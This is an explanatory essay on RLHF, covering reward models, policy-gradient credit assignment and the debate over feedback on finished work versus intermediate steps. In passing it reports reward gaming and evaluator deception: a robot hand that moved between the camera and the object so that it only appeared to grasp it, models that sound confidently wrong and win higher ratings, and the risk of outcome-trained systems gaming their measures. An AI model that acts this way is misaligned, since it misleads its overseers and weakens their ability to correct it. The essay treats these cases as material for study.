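# RLHF feedback on finished work: what it fails to correct, and whether feedback on intermediate steps would help

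## How preference feedback trains a model and when it arrives

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' output. It suits goals that are easier to recognise than to define, such as a helpful answer or a good summary. Researchers first used it on agents in video games and simulated control tasks. OpenAI then applied it to language models, and the method became widely known after the company released ChatGPT in late 2022.

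In RLHF, a person usually compares two finished answers and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Critics object that the person judges only the finished answer, though the model made many decisions while producing it, and some may be wrong without making the answer look worse. How serious this objection is, and whether feedback on intermediate steps would resolve it, depends on how the person's judgements change the model.

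Suppose a highway authority asks an AI system whether a bridge needs repair. The system chooses which reports to read from a folder of inspection reports. It discards one reading as a sensor fault, converts units, estimates how fast a crack is growing, and writes "safe for two years" above a short summary. The evaluator, meaning whoever supplies the feedback, is an engineer who reads only the verdict and the summary. The trajectory is the full record of the attempt, from the first report opened to the final line. The policy is the model being trained, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next actions. For a language model, the next action is a token, which is a word or part of one.

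### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because its developers have trained it to imitate good answers. The developers then collect human comparisons of answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers gathered several summaries of each Reddit post in their dataset. Some came from the current policy (the model being trained), some came from the policy before this training, and some were the original reference summaries. Human evaluators compared the summaries in pairs and chose the better one. For the bridge, the policy might write one assessment that ends in "safe for two years" and another that ends in "repair within six months", and the engineer would choose between them.

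People cannot judge every answer that a model writes during training, so a reward model stands in for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, derives the standard version from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. With $p = e^{r}$, so that the score *r* can take any value, the chance that an evaluator prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ on prompt *x* becomes

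$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs. The penalty is about 0.05 when the preferred answer already leads by 3 and about 3.05 when it trails by 3, so the pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong change it most.

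The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, so a score of 2 on its own doesn't indicate whether a bridge assessment is sound. The score also applies to the whole answer. In the usual design, as Lambert describes it, a small added layer computes the score from the network's internal state at the last token.

A comparison records which answer the evaluator preferred, but not why. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives the example of two models' answers to a question about who is president of South Africa. One answer was "Jacob Zuma". The other contained Cyril Ramaphosa's name, a caution that political positions can change, and advice to check a recent source. The evaluator preferred the second. The label would be the same whether the name, the caution or the length decided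 the preference, so the reward model has to learn the reason from many other pairs.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly evaluators prefer one option to another. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives an example in which evaluators always see that action A is worth 1. Action B is worth 10, but they recognise its value only 40% of the time and otherwise judge it to be worth nothing. A wins 60% of the comparisons, even though the evaluators' own estimates of B average 4. Evaluators also disagree with one another, and the same survey reports agreement rates of 63% to 77% in three large RLHF projects.

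In the last stage the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the policy before this stage of training. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Without such a penalty, the policy can learn to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly, and Casper and colleagues note that language models trained this way often produce nonsense. Over-optimisation means training so hard against an imperfect reward that the reward rises while real quality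 falls.

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. With DPO, too, the evaluator compares whole answers.

### Where the score enters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, describes its training set-up as a "bandit", a problem with a single decision. The environment presents a prompt, the policy responds, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. This treats the entire response as one action.

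A language model nevertheless writes one token at a time, and the training algorithm needs a reward for each. The recipe in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) is typical. The reward model's score goes to the last token only, and every token carries its own small penalty for departing from the reference model. For an answer of *T* tokens:

$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\begin{cases}r(x,y)&\text{if }t=T\\0&\text{if }t<T.\end{cases}$$

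Apart from the penalty, the reward is zero until the answer is complete, so neither the dropped sensor reading nor the unit conversion has a reward of its own.

The algorithm carries the final score back to the earlier tokens. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook as a whole, puts the core of these algorithms, the policy gradient, in one line:

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

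The gradient on the right is the direction to change the model's parameters $\theta$ to make token $y_t$ more likely after the prompt and the tokens already written. The number $\Psi_t$ sets the size of the change, and a negative value makes the token less likely. The engineer's opinion of the bridge assessment can affect the model only through $\Psi_t$.

The simplest choice for $\Psi_t$ is the return, the sum of all rewards from token *t* to the end. Other uses of reinforcement learning usually discount distant rewards, so that they count for less than near ones. RLHF for language models normally doesn't, because the score applies to the answer as a whole. Without discounting, and leaving the penalties aside, the return at every token equals the final score.

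Most methods subtract a baseline from the return to get the advantage, which is how much better an action or attempt did than the policy's average from the same point. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that also limits how far a single update can push a token's probability. PPO estimates the baseline with a value function, another network that predicts at each token how the attempt will turn out, so different tokens can get different advantages. In a toy example from Lambert, four tokens of a good answer receive advantages of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5, whereas a method without a value function would give each of them 1. These differences come from the network's predictions, not from an evaluator judging individual tokens.

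Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which a team at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value function and saves the memory it takes up. The policy makes *G* attempts at the same prompt, each attempt receives a reward $r_i$, and the advantage of attempt *i* is its distance from the group's average in standard deviations:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

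Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Suppose the policy writes eight assessments of the bridge, of which two earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the advantage is about 1.73 for each successful attempt and about −0.58 for each of the others. If "safe for two years" is one of the two successes, the update reinforces every part of that attempt with the same weight of 1.73: the choice of reports, the discarded reading, the conversion, the crack estimate and the verdict. If all eight attempts had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from them.

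Training over many attempts can still make an error less likely, even if the error appeared in a successful attempt. How well this works depends on credit assignment, which means determining how much each step contributed to the outcome. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) notes that giving every token the same advantage can make the updates noisier. The earlier *DeepSeekMath* included a variant with a reward after each reasoning step.

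### Timing, grain and content

People who ask for "richer" feedback may mean a change in its timing, grain or content. Timing is whether the judgement comes after the work is finished or while the system can still change course. Grain is how much of the work each judgement covers, from the whole attempt down to one step. Content is how much information the judgement contains, which is at most one bit for a choice between two answers. An engineer could vary each of these separately.

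| What the engineer does | Timing | Grain | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better of two finished assessments | After | Whole | One bit |
| Rates a finished assessment from 1 to 5 | After | Whole | A number |
| Goes through the full record and marks each step right or wrong | After | Step | One bit per step |
| Writes that the discarded reading looks genuine, once the work is done | After | Step | Words |
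| Allows or forbids discarding the reading before the system goes on | During | Step | One bit |
| Tells the system halfway through that it has opened too few reports | During | The work so far | Words |

Marking every step of a finished record, for instance, makes the feedback more detailed but no earlier. By then the crack estimate is already based on the faulty data, so the marks can help only future attempts. A veto halfway through could rescue the current attempt, but it gives only a yes-or-no judgment.

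RLHF's definition allows feedback on unfinished work, but language models are usually trained with feedback only on finished work. In TAMER, an early system that Lambert counts among RLHF's ancestors, people scored each of an agent's actions in turn. In the 2017 study that set the pattern for modern RLHF, people compared segments of an agent's behaviour in Atari games. Lambert reports that chatbot developers normally collect a preference only on the final turn of a conversation. Some collect one at every turn, and the conversation then usually continues from the answer the evaluator chose, so the choice also affects what the model has to respond to next.

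Richer feedback is harder to give or to use, and Casper and colleagues regard this trade-off as fundamental to RLHF. Ratings convey more information than comparisons, but they take more mental effort, and different evaluators use the scale differently. Evaluators need the skill to do the task themselves in order to correct it. Comments in ordinary language can convey a great deal, but imprecise language is hard to turn into a reward. Feedback on smaller parts of the work requires more judgements, which soon becomes tedious. Developers also do not always use the detail they collect. In early work at Anthropic, evaluators marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but the researchers reduced each mark to "better" or "worse" before training the reward model.

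### Judgements, checks and consequences

The source of the reward matters as well as its form. A reward can come from somebody's judgement of the work, as a preference does, or from a fixed procedure that checks the outcome. For example, if a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, a program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise, regardless of the model's reasoning. For code, the procedure runs the model's program against a set of tests, sometimes with partial credit for passing some of them. Training on such checked outcomes is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

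Scoring an attempt with an automatic check removes the influence of an evaluator's taste and fatigue. The feedback is usually still one number at the end of the attempt, and GRPO handles that number exactly as it handles a preference-based score. Part of the objection to end-of-task feedback therefore applies to automatic checks too.

Neither a preference nor a check measures what happens when somebody acts on the work. A program could verify the unit conversion on the day of the assessment, but nothing available that day can verify "safe for two years". The engineer approves the assessment, the reward model learns from the approval, and the policy changes long before the bridge holds or fails. Casper and colleagues similarly say that reward models learn human approval, not human benefit. They cite an experiment in which people trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object while watching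 flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked to the evaluators like a hand approaching its target.

### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

InstructGPT's developers used preferences for the main part of its training, with about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage. Lambert's textbook (November 2026 version) describes preference training as one of three methods that developers combine after first training a model on large amounts of text. Imitating good answers teaches the model the question-and-answer format, preferences shape style and other qualities that are hard to specify, and training on checked outcomes improves mathematics, code and similar skills.

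Developers have shifted their emphasis from preference data towards problems with checkable answers. Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2024, used about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek reversed that emphasis with R1 in January 2025, running reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the results stopped improving and bringing in reward models of general preferences near the end. In 2026, several developers train separate specialist models with a great deal of reinforcement learning in fields such as coding, then teach a single model to match them. The companies behind the leading closed models publish too little for outsiders to tell how much preference data they use.

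Many of the preferences now come from AI models instead of people. Anthropic started this practice in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a model compares two answers using a written principle. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI judge's costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says, human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but carry biases that training can build into the model. He expects large projects to keep paying for some human data.

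AI judges have also made it possible to use reinforcement learning on tasks that have no checkable answer. Developers write a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt, and a judge model grades each answer against it. In one example from the textbook, the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric has ten criteria, including that the answer lists exactly five artefacts and that each comes from a different culture and period. Ten criteria give more information than a single preference, but the judge applies them to the finished list.

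## The argument that judging finished work misses the decisions behind it

The complaint that learners get too little information from a single result at the end is older than RLHF. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that a learner has to get "much more information" out of each game it plays. He proposed breaking the problem into goals and subgoals, so that the subgoals behind a goal would be reinforced when it was achieved and inhibited when it was not. Marvin Minsky opened *7.6 Reinforcement and Reward*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, with Newell's remark.

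Researchers now make a similar argument about language models and feedback on finished answers. Put together from several papers, it has five premises:

1. The quality of the work depends on decisions that the model makes on the way.
2. One judgement of the finished work reveals little about which decisions were good.
3. Training cannot recover the missing information.
4. Some errors therefore persist, and training even reinforces some of them.
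5. Feedback on the steps would correct these errors.

### How much each premise claims

Few people dispute that decisions made along the way matter (premise 1). Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper on mathematical reasoning, that a single logical error is enough to derail a much longer solution. In mathematics, then, the steps matter because they lead to the answer. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) go further in *Iterated Decomposition*, arguing that for long-range forecasts and the policies based on them, the process matters as much as the output, because a forecast's quality depends on its assumptions, evidence and reasoning.

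The claim that one judgement reveals little (premise 2) has a formal version. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a theoretical paper on where to inspect multi-stage work, defines outcome supervision as learning from pairs

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}=\{(\tau^{(i)},R^{(i)})\}_{i=1}^{n},$$

where $\tau^{(i)}$ is the full trajectory of attempt *i* and $R^{(i)}$ is its outcome. The learner can see what happened at each step, but not whether the step was correct.

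A small calculation gives a sense of the loss. Suppose the bridge assessment rests on five decisions, each of which has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and any wrong decision spoils the verdict. The engineer then rejects 41% of assessments. After a rejection, the chance that the unit conversion in particular was wrong is

$$P(\text{conversion wrong}\mid\text{rejected})=\frac{0.1}{1-0.9^{5}}\approx 0.24.$$

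The rejection raises the probability that the conversion is wrong from 10% to 24%, which is some help. With fifty decisions instead of five, 99.5% of assessments fail, and a rejection raises that probability only to 10.05%. Lightman and colleagues make the same point about hard mathematics problems, where most attempts contain an error somewhere, so learning that one more attempt failed provides little information.

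Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) similarly object in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* that preferences between long answers do not show where the errors are. The AI company Thinking Machines explains in *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post, that reinforcement learning teaches a fixed number of bits per attempt, however many tokens the attempt contains. A model that answers "21" to an arithmetic question learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether it mixed up the order of operations or made an arithmetic slip. The post compares this to learning chess by playing games without a coach.

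Whether training can recover the missing information (premise 3) is much more contentious. A chess player without a coach improves by playing many games, and a model can similarly learn to avoid errors that lower its average score. Many supporters of step-level feedback accept this and object only that the process is inefficient, as Thinking Machines does for many applications of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes the problem to how little information "scalar outcome rewards" (one number per attempt) carry, rather than to reinforcement learning itself.

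Some errors, though, really cannot be corrected using feedback on finished work alone. *The Critical Horizon* explains that a learner who sees only outcomes can test a step only if correct and incorrect versions of it lead to different distributions of outcomes. If the distributions are the same, more attempts will not help. How many attempts the learner needs when they differ is a theoretical question.

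The claim that errors persist (premise 4) therefore covers two situations. Training may remove an error slowly because the score doesn't locate it, or may never remove it because the error doesn't affect the score. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes the second, noting that labels on steps often reveal errors that are invisible in final answers. Reppert and colleagues worry that this may lead a model that learns from favourable evaluations to produce work that looks good, and even systematic, but is worse in just the ways that are hard to measure.

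Feedback on the steps would help (premise 5) only if the faulty step appears in the record, the evaluator recognises the fault, and training makes good use of the label. Reppert and colleagues describe a case where checking the steps worked. They built a program that used a language model to find out which placebo a clinical trial had used. When the program gave a wrong answer, its developers could see whether it had picked the wrong section of the paper or misread the right one, and they repaired that part. But the developers were editing a program by hand, and they already knew the correct answers, which an engineer marking a new bridge assessment would not.

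### Tasks with no outcome to learn from

Later papers on step-level feedback often cite *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, the organisation that developed the AI research assistant Elicit. Stuhlmüller and Byun say the essay contains almost no new ideas and credit any new ones mainly to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* places AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimise the whole system for its final results. At the other, they divide the task into steps that people can understand, and they supervise each step directly.

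Stuhlmüller and Byun's main practical argument concerns tasks whose results don't arrive in time, such as policy decisions, theoretical research, and long-range forecasting of, for example, the effects of vaccines over decades. Collecting outcomes for long-horizon tasks is "somewhere between expensive and impossible", while outcomes are plentiful for keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations. Stuhlmüller and Byun fear that AI will become good at predicting consequences 30 minutes ahead but stay poor at predicting them 30 years ahead. They also argue that, in the longer term, training a powerful system on outcomes would be unsafe because it would learn to game the measures.

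People often trust work because they understand how it was done, even if they haven't seen results from similar work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. Archaeologists date the earliest stone tools from the surrounding sediment, whose iron-bearing minerals record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when the sediment was laid down. Stuhlmüller and Byun want AI systems to earn trust in the same way. To decide whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a system might search for studies and drop those with a different population, no randomised control or a high risk of bias. It would then combine the remaining studies, or broaden the question if none remained. A reader can check each of these steps without knowing whether the supplements work.

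Their "outcomes" are not quite the same as end-of-task feedback. In one of their examples, an outcome-based business adviser learns from the returns on its decisions, not from anyone's opinion of its plans. Reppert and colleagues explain that this distinction is easy to miss because, for a summary or a simple piece of code, the output is the outcome that people care about. They accept that end-of-task feedback works well for such tasks, since people can readily tell good outputs from bad. For a forecast, as for the bridge verdict, the outcome comes long after the judgement.

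The argument depends on dividing long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, which Stuhlmüller and Byun call the fundamental problem to solve. Their examples also partly obscure how hard it can be to check whether supervising the steps produces good results. Astronomers could rely on the plan for the Webb telescope because engineers had seen its kinds of parts work before. For a 30-year policy forecast, the lack of outcomes rules out end-to-end training, and it also makes it hard to find out whether approved steps add up to accurate forecasts. Although supervising the steps doesn't show that the reasoning works, it is valuable because it keeps the reasoning open to criticism.

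The concern has become more pressing as developers rely more on checked outcomes. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) list alignment research, diplomacy and moral philosophy among the "fuzzy" tasks that no automatic check can grade. They focus on cases where experts can still judge the work but have time for only a small part of it. They collect natural-language comments on whole pieces of work, which changes the content of the feedback but does not break it down by intermediate step.

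### The case for judging the finished work

The value of a step may be clear only in the context of the whole work. *3.2 Goals and Rewards*, a set of notes on Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, gives the usual advice for chess, which is to reward a win with 1, a draw with 0 and a loss with −1, and to give nothing for capturing pieces. A program rewarded for captures may take pieces and still lose the game. More generally, a step may bring no immediate benefit, or even do harm, and still contribute to long-term success (Silver and Sutton, 2025, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*). An engineer grading each step of a bridge assessment might count the time spent on forty-year-old drawings as wasted, even if the drawings later explain a strange reading.

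End-of-task feedback also leaves the model free to find methods its evaluators would not have thought of. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, which earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by trial and error, and learned to prove theorems quite differently from people. An evaluator who rewarded only familiar steps might have prevented it from learning those methods.

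However, AlphaProof had a proof checker. Silver and Sutton object to any rating that people give before seeing the consequences, including an ordinary RLHF preference. They argue that an agent cannot discover strategies that its human rater undervalues, whether the rater looks at one step or at the finished work. So their argument favours checked outcomes and measured consequences over opinions about steps or finished work.

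Measuring outcomes can also let an evaluator give feedback without understanding the method. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of laying out a computer chip. A program can improve a layout using measurements such as power consumption and area, whereas someone giving feedback on each step would need detailed knowledge of chip design.

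Feedback on steps also takes far more human labelling than feedback on final answers. In mathematics experiments at DeepMind, Uesato and colleagues needed one to four tokens of human labelling per problem when the model learned from final answers alone, and hundreds when it learned from worked solutions. Lightman and colleagues used about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions, whereas a program could check the final answers without human labelling.

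The gap in labelling effort is smaller when there is no answer to check against. Lightman and colleagues note that a person who must decide whether a long solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway, so recording the location adds little work. Wu and colleagues found that workers took about six minutes per question to mark the errors in one answer, and about the same time to compare four answers in pairs. Whether marking errors is the better use of that time depends on how much a model learns from each kind of feedback.

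Reliability is the other practical attraction of outcome feedback. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as sparse but hard to game if the checker is trustworthy, whereas a learned model that scores steps can be biased or exploited. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric, and note that it replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. Uesato and colleagues offer a sensible rule of thumb, which is to use outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback elsewhere. Most of the disagreement is then about how many important tasks have such a measure, which the bridge assessment lacks, at least when the engineer reads it.

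### Five classes of error

Feedback on steps helps with some kinds of error more than others. Suppose a crack in a bridge is 10 mm long, becomes dangerous at 30 mm, and appears to be growing by 8 mm a year. At that rate it would reach 30 mm in two and a half years, so calling the bridge safe for two years looks right.

| Class of error | On the bridge | Effect on the engineer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
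| Unlocated | A unit slip turns 8 mm a year into 80 mm, and the verdict becomes "repair within three months" | Lowers it, without showing which step was wrong |
| Masked | The system doubles both the growth rate and the remaining margin, and the verdict stays the same | None |
| Hidden | The system discards a genuine reading and leaves it out of the summary | None, because the engineer cannot see it |
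| Misjudged | The system bases the growth rate on two measurements and states it with confidence | None, or a better rating, because the engineer trusts it |
| Delayed | The crack speeds up and the bridge becomes unsafe within two years | None yet |

The usual example of why a single judgement is uninformative (premise 2) is an error that the judgement does not locate. If a model chooses sensible reports but makes a conversion error and concludes that a sound bridge is unsafe, an engineer who knows the bridge is sound rejects the verdict. An algorithm such as GRPO then discourages the choice of reports along with the error. Training can still reduce such errors over many attempts, so only the weaker version of premise 3 applies, and labelling the conversion step would mainly reduce the number of attempts needed.

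Masked errors fit the claim that training reinforces mistakes (premise 4). Uesato and colleagues give a small example from a model trained on final answers. When asked how many face masks a man uses every two days, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer, 12. In the bridge example, whether training corrects the two slips depends on why they occur together. If they are independent, some attempts will contain only one, reach a wrong verdict and score badly, so training will discourage each slip. If both come from one habit, such as misreading the scale of a drawing, they cancel every time and never affect the score. The habit becomes dangerous on the next bridge, where the margin comes from a drawing but the growth rate comes from a sensor, so the errors no longer cancel. An engineer who checked the steps could catch the habit, so this case supports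 premise 5.

The engineer would give the same rating whether the dropped reading was genuine or faulty. That information is missing before training begins, so premise 2 holds in its strictest form. Having the engineer read the full record could help even without a score for each step, because the dropped reading could then lower the overall score. A label on the step itself would also show where the problem occurred.

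*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models rewarded only for their final judgement of an agent's attempt also became better at finding its first wrong step, by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. This counts against a sweeping version of premise 3. But the gains were smaller and less even than in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that agents may fail through missing actions, insufficient evidence or unproductive exploration rather than a clearly invalid step. Some hidden errors therefore leave no wrong step to label, such as when the system never opens the report that contains the alarming reading.

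Misjudged errors are the hardest case for premise 5. The engineer sees the growth estimate and accepts it, perhaps because it is stated confidently. Casper and colleagues note that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and that people may rate them more highly for it. Asking the same engineer to mark each step could make matters worse, because the weak estimate would then be rewarded separately. Seeing the process doesn't guarantee better judgement either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed an AI agent's work often defended a wrong answer by pointing to its "reasonable" process. The engineer needs expertise, time or help with checking, which finer labels don't provide.

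Nobody can mark the delayed error on the day of the assessment, whether they judge the whole assessment or each step. The eventual result is also an imperfect guide to the quality of the decisions (premise 1), because a careful assessment may turn out wrong if the crack starts growing faster, and a careless one may turn out right. Stuhlmüller and Byun would have the engineer judge the reasoning now. Silver and Sutton would prefer to learn from what happens to the bridge, but that means waiting two years for a single result, which would still not show which decision was wrong.

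## Can training trace one score back to the step that earned it?

Some errors do change the final score. The unit slip in the bridge assessment leads to a wrong verdict, so the engineer will approve fewer of the assessments that contain it. But the score also reflects every other decision in the attempt. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the credit assignment problem as determining which actions caused the observed return. If training can identify those actions from final scores alone, step labels would correct these errors sooner but wouldn't correct any that training would otherwise miss.

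### Learning from many scored attempts

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so whenever the engineer approves an assessment that contains the slip, training makes the slip more likely. Over many attempts, though, the slip still becomes rarer. Suppose it occurs in 10% of attempts, and the engineer approves 80% of the assessments without it and 60% of those with it. Approval scores 1 and rejection scores 0, so the average score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78. Leaving aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation, an approved attempt has an advantage of +0.22 and a rejected one an advantage of −0.78. The average advantages are then

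$$\text{with the slip: } 0.6(0.22)+0.4(-0.78)=-0.18,\qquad \text{without it: } 0.8(0.22)+0.2(-0.78)=+0.02.$$

Most attempts that contain the slip reinforce it, but the rejected attempts have a larger total effect. A harmless habit, such as a particular date format, appears equally often in approved and rejected assessments, so its average advantage is zero and its probability drifts by chance.

This works even if nobody knows where the slip is, but the policy has to make the slip in some attempts and not in others. If every attempt contained it, training would have no attempts without it for comparison and could not identify the conversion as the cause, even though the slip lowered every score.

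The number of attempts needed depends on how much the slip matters and how often it occurs. Let *q* be the share of attempts with the slip, $p_1$ the approval rate with it and $p_0$ the rate without it. After *n* attempts, the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{qn}+\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{(1-q)n}}.$$

Setting the true difference equal to two standard errors gives

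$$n=\frac{4}{(p_0-p_1)^2}\left[\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{q}+\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{1-q}\right].$$

With approval rates of 80% and 60%, this is 100 × (2.4 + 0.178), or about 260 attempts. If the slip cuts approval only from 80% to 78%, it is 10,000 × (1.716 + 0.178), or about 19,000 attempts.

| Share of attempts with the slip | Approval without it | Approval with it | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 60% | 260 |
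| 10% | 80% | 78% | 19,000 |
| 1% | 80% | 60% | 2,400 |
| 1% | 80% | 78% | 170,000 |

Two standard errors is a low threshold. With that many attempts, the observed difference would pass it only about half the time, and passing it 80% of the time would take about twice as many attempts. False alarms are also likely when there are many steps to check, since two or three of every fifty harmless habits would pass by luck.

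Training doesn't run this test, but its updates contain the same noise. How much that matters depends on who supplies the scores. A program that checks answers can score 19,000 attempts given enough computing power, but an engineer couldn't realistically score that many. Even InstructGPT's final stage used only about 31,000 prompts. A reward model helps because it can score any number of attempts and apply what it learned from one bridge to others. But it first has to learn from human comparisons that the slip is bad, and small effects are hard to detect in those comparisons too. An engineer who checked the conversion itself could mark it wrong the first time it appeared.

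Long tasks make the noise worse. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn task. Sampling more attempts helps somewhat. In an experiment in *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026), enlarging GRPO's groups from 4×4 to 8×8 raised its final score from 53.8 to 56.2, while a method that spreads credit over tokens according to the model's internal computation reached 61.4. The larger-group result comes from a single training run, so the true gap between the two methods could be smaller or larger. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) warns that finer credit introduces instability that may outweigh its benefits over long training.

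### Recovering step rewards from totals

The calculation above treats one slip at a time. A learner can do better by using all the attempts together, much as someone could work out the price of each item in a supermarket from enough shopping lists and their totals. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, learning a sequence of decisions from total rewards is statistically no harder than learning it from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

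They assume a fixed dataset of attempts by some policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$. At each step *h* the policy is in a state $s_h$ and takes an action $a_h$, which earns a true reward $r^\star(s_h,a_h)$. With process supervision the learner sees each of these rewards. With outcome supervision it sees only their sum, $R=\sum_{h=1}^{H} r^\star(s_h,a_h)$, where *H* is the number of steps. The learner then looks through a set of candidate reward functions $\mathcal{R}$ for the one whose sums best match the recorded totals:

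$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\sum_{(\tau,R)}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)-R\Big)^2.$$

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true total that a policy $\pi$ would earn, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average total according to the learned step rewards. Theorem 1 assumes that $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward function and that totals lie between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every policy $\pi$,

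$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathsf{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}_O|}},$$

where $|\mathcal{D}_O|$ is the number of attempts and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. Four times as many attempts halve the error. If the task doubles in length, eight times as many attempts keep the error bound where it was, provided the other terms stay the same. Once the learner has $\hat r$, it can use it to fill in step rewards for a second batch of attempts and pass them to any algorithm designed for step rewards.

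The term $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ measures how well the data cover the situations and actions that the new policy would meet. For each state and action at each step, Jia and colleagues divide the probability that the new policy reaches that state and chooses that action by the same probability for $\pi_{\text{off}}$. $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ is the largest of these ratios, so a high value means poor coverage.

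Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and earlier choices don't affect later states. The data come from a policy that chooses at random, and the new policy always takes option A. At each step the new policy is twice as likely to take A, so $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ is 2. Over whole attempts, the ratio is $2^{20}$, or about a million. Researchers had generally expected the data requirements of outcome supervision to depend on the whole-attempt ratio, but the theorem shows that they can depend on the per-step ratio instead.

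The learned rewards could match every total and still be wrong about the steps, say 0.3 too high at one and 0.3 too low at another. The proof addresses this using the fact that many attempts pass through the same intermediate state, with different steps before and after it. What happens after the state depends only on the state, so if the errors before it varied between attempts, the errors after it couldn't reliably cancel them, and the totals would stop matching. Errors that always cancel can remain, but they don't change the totals.

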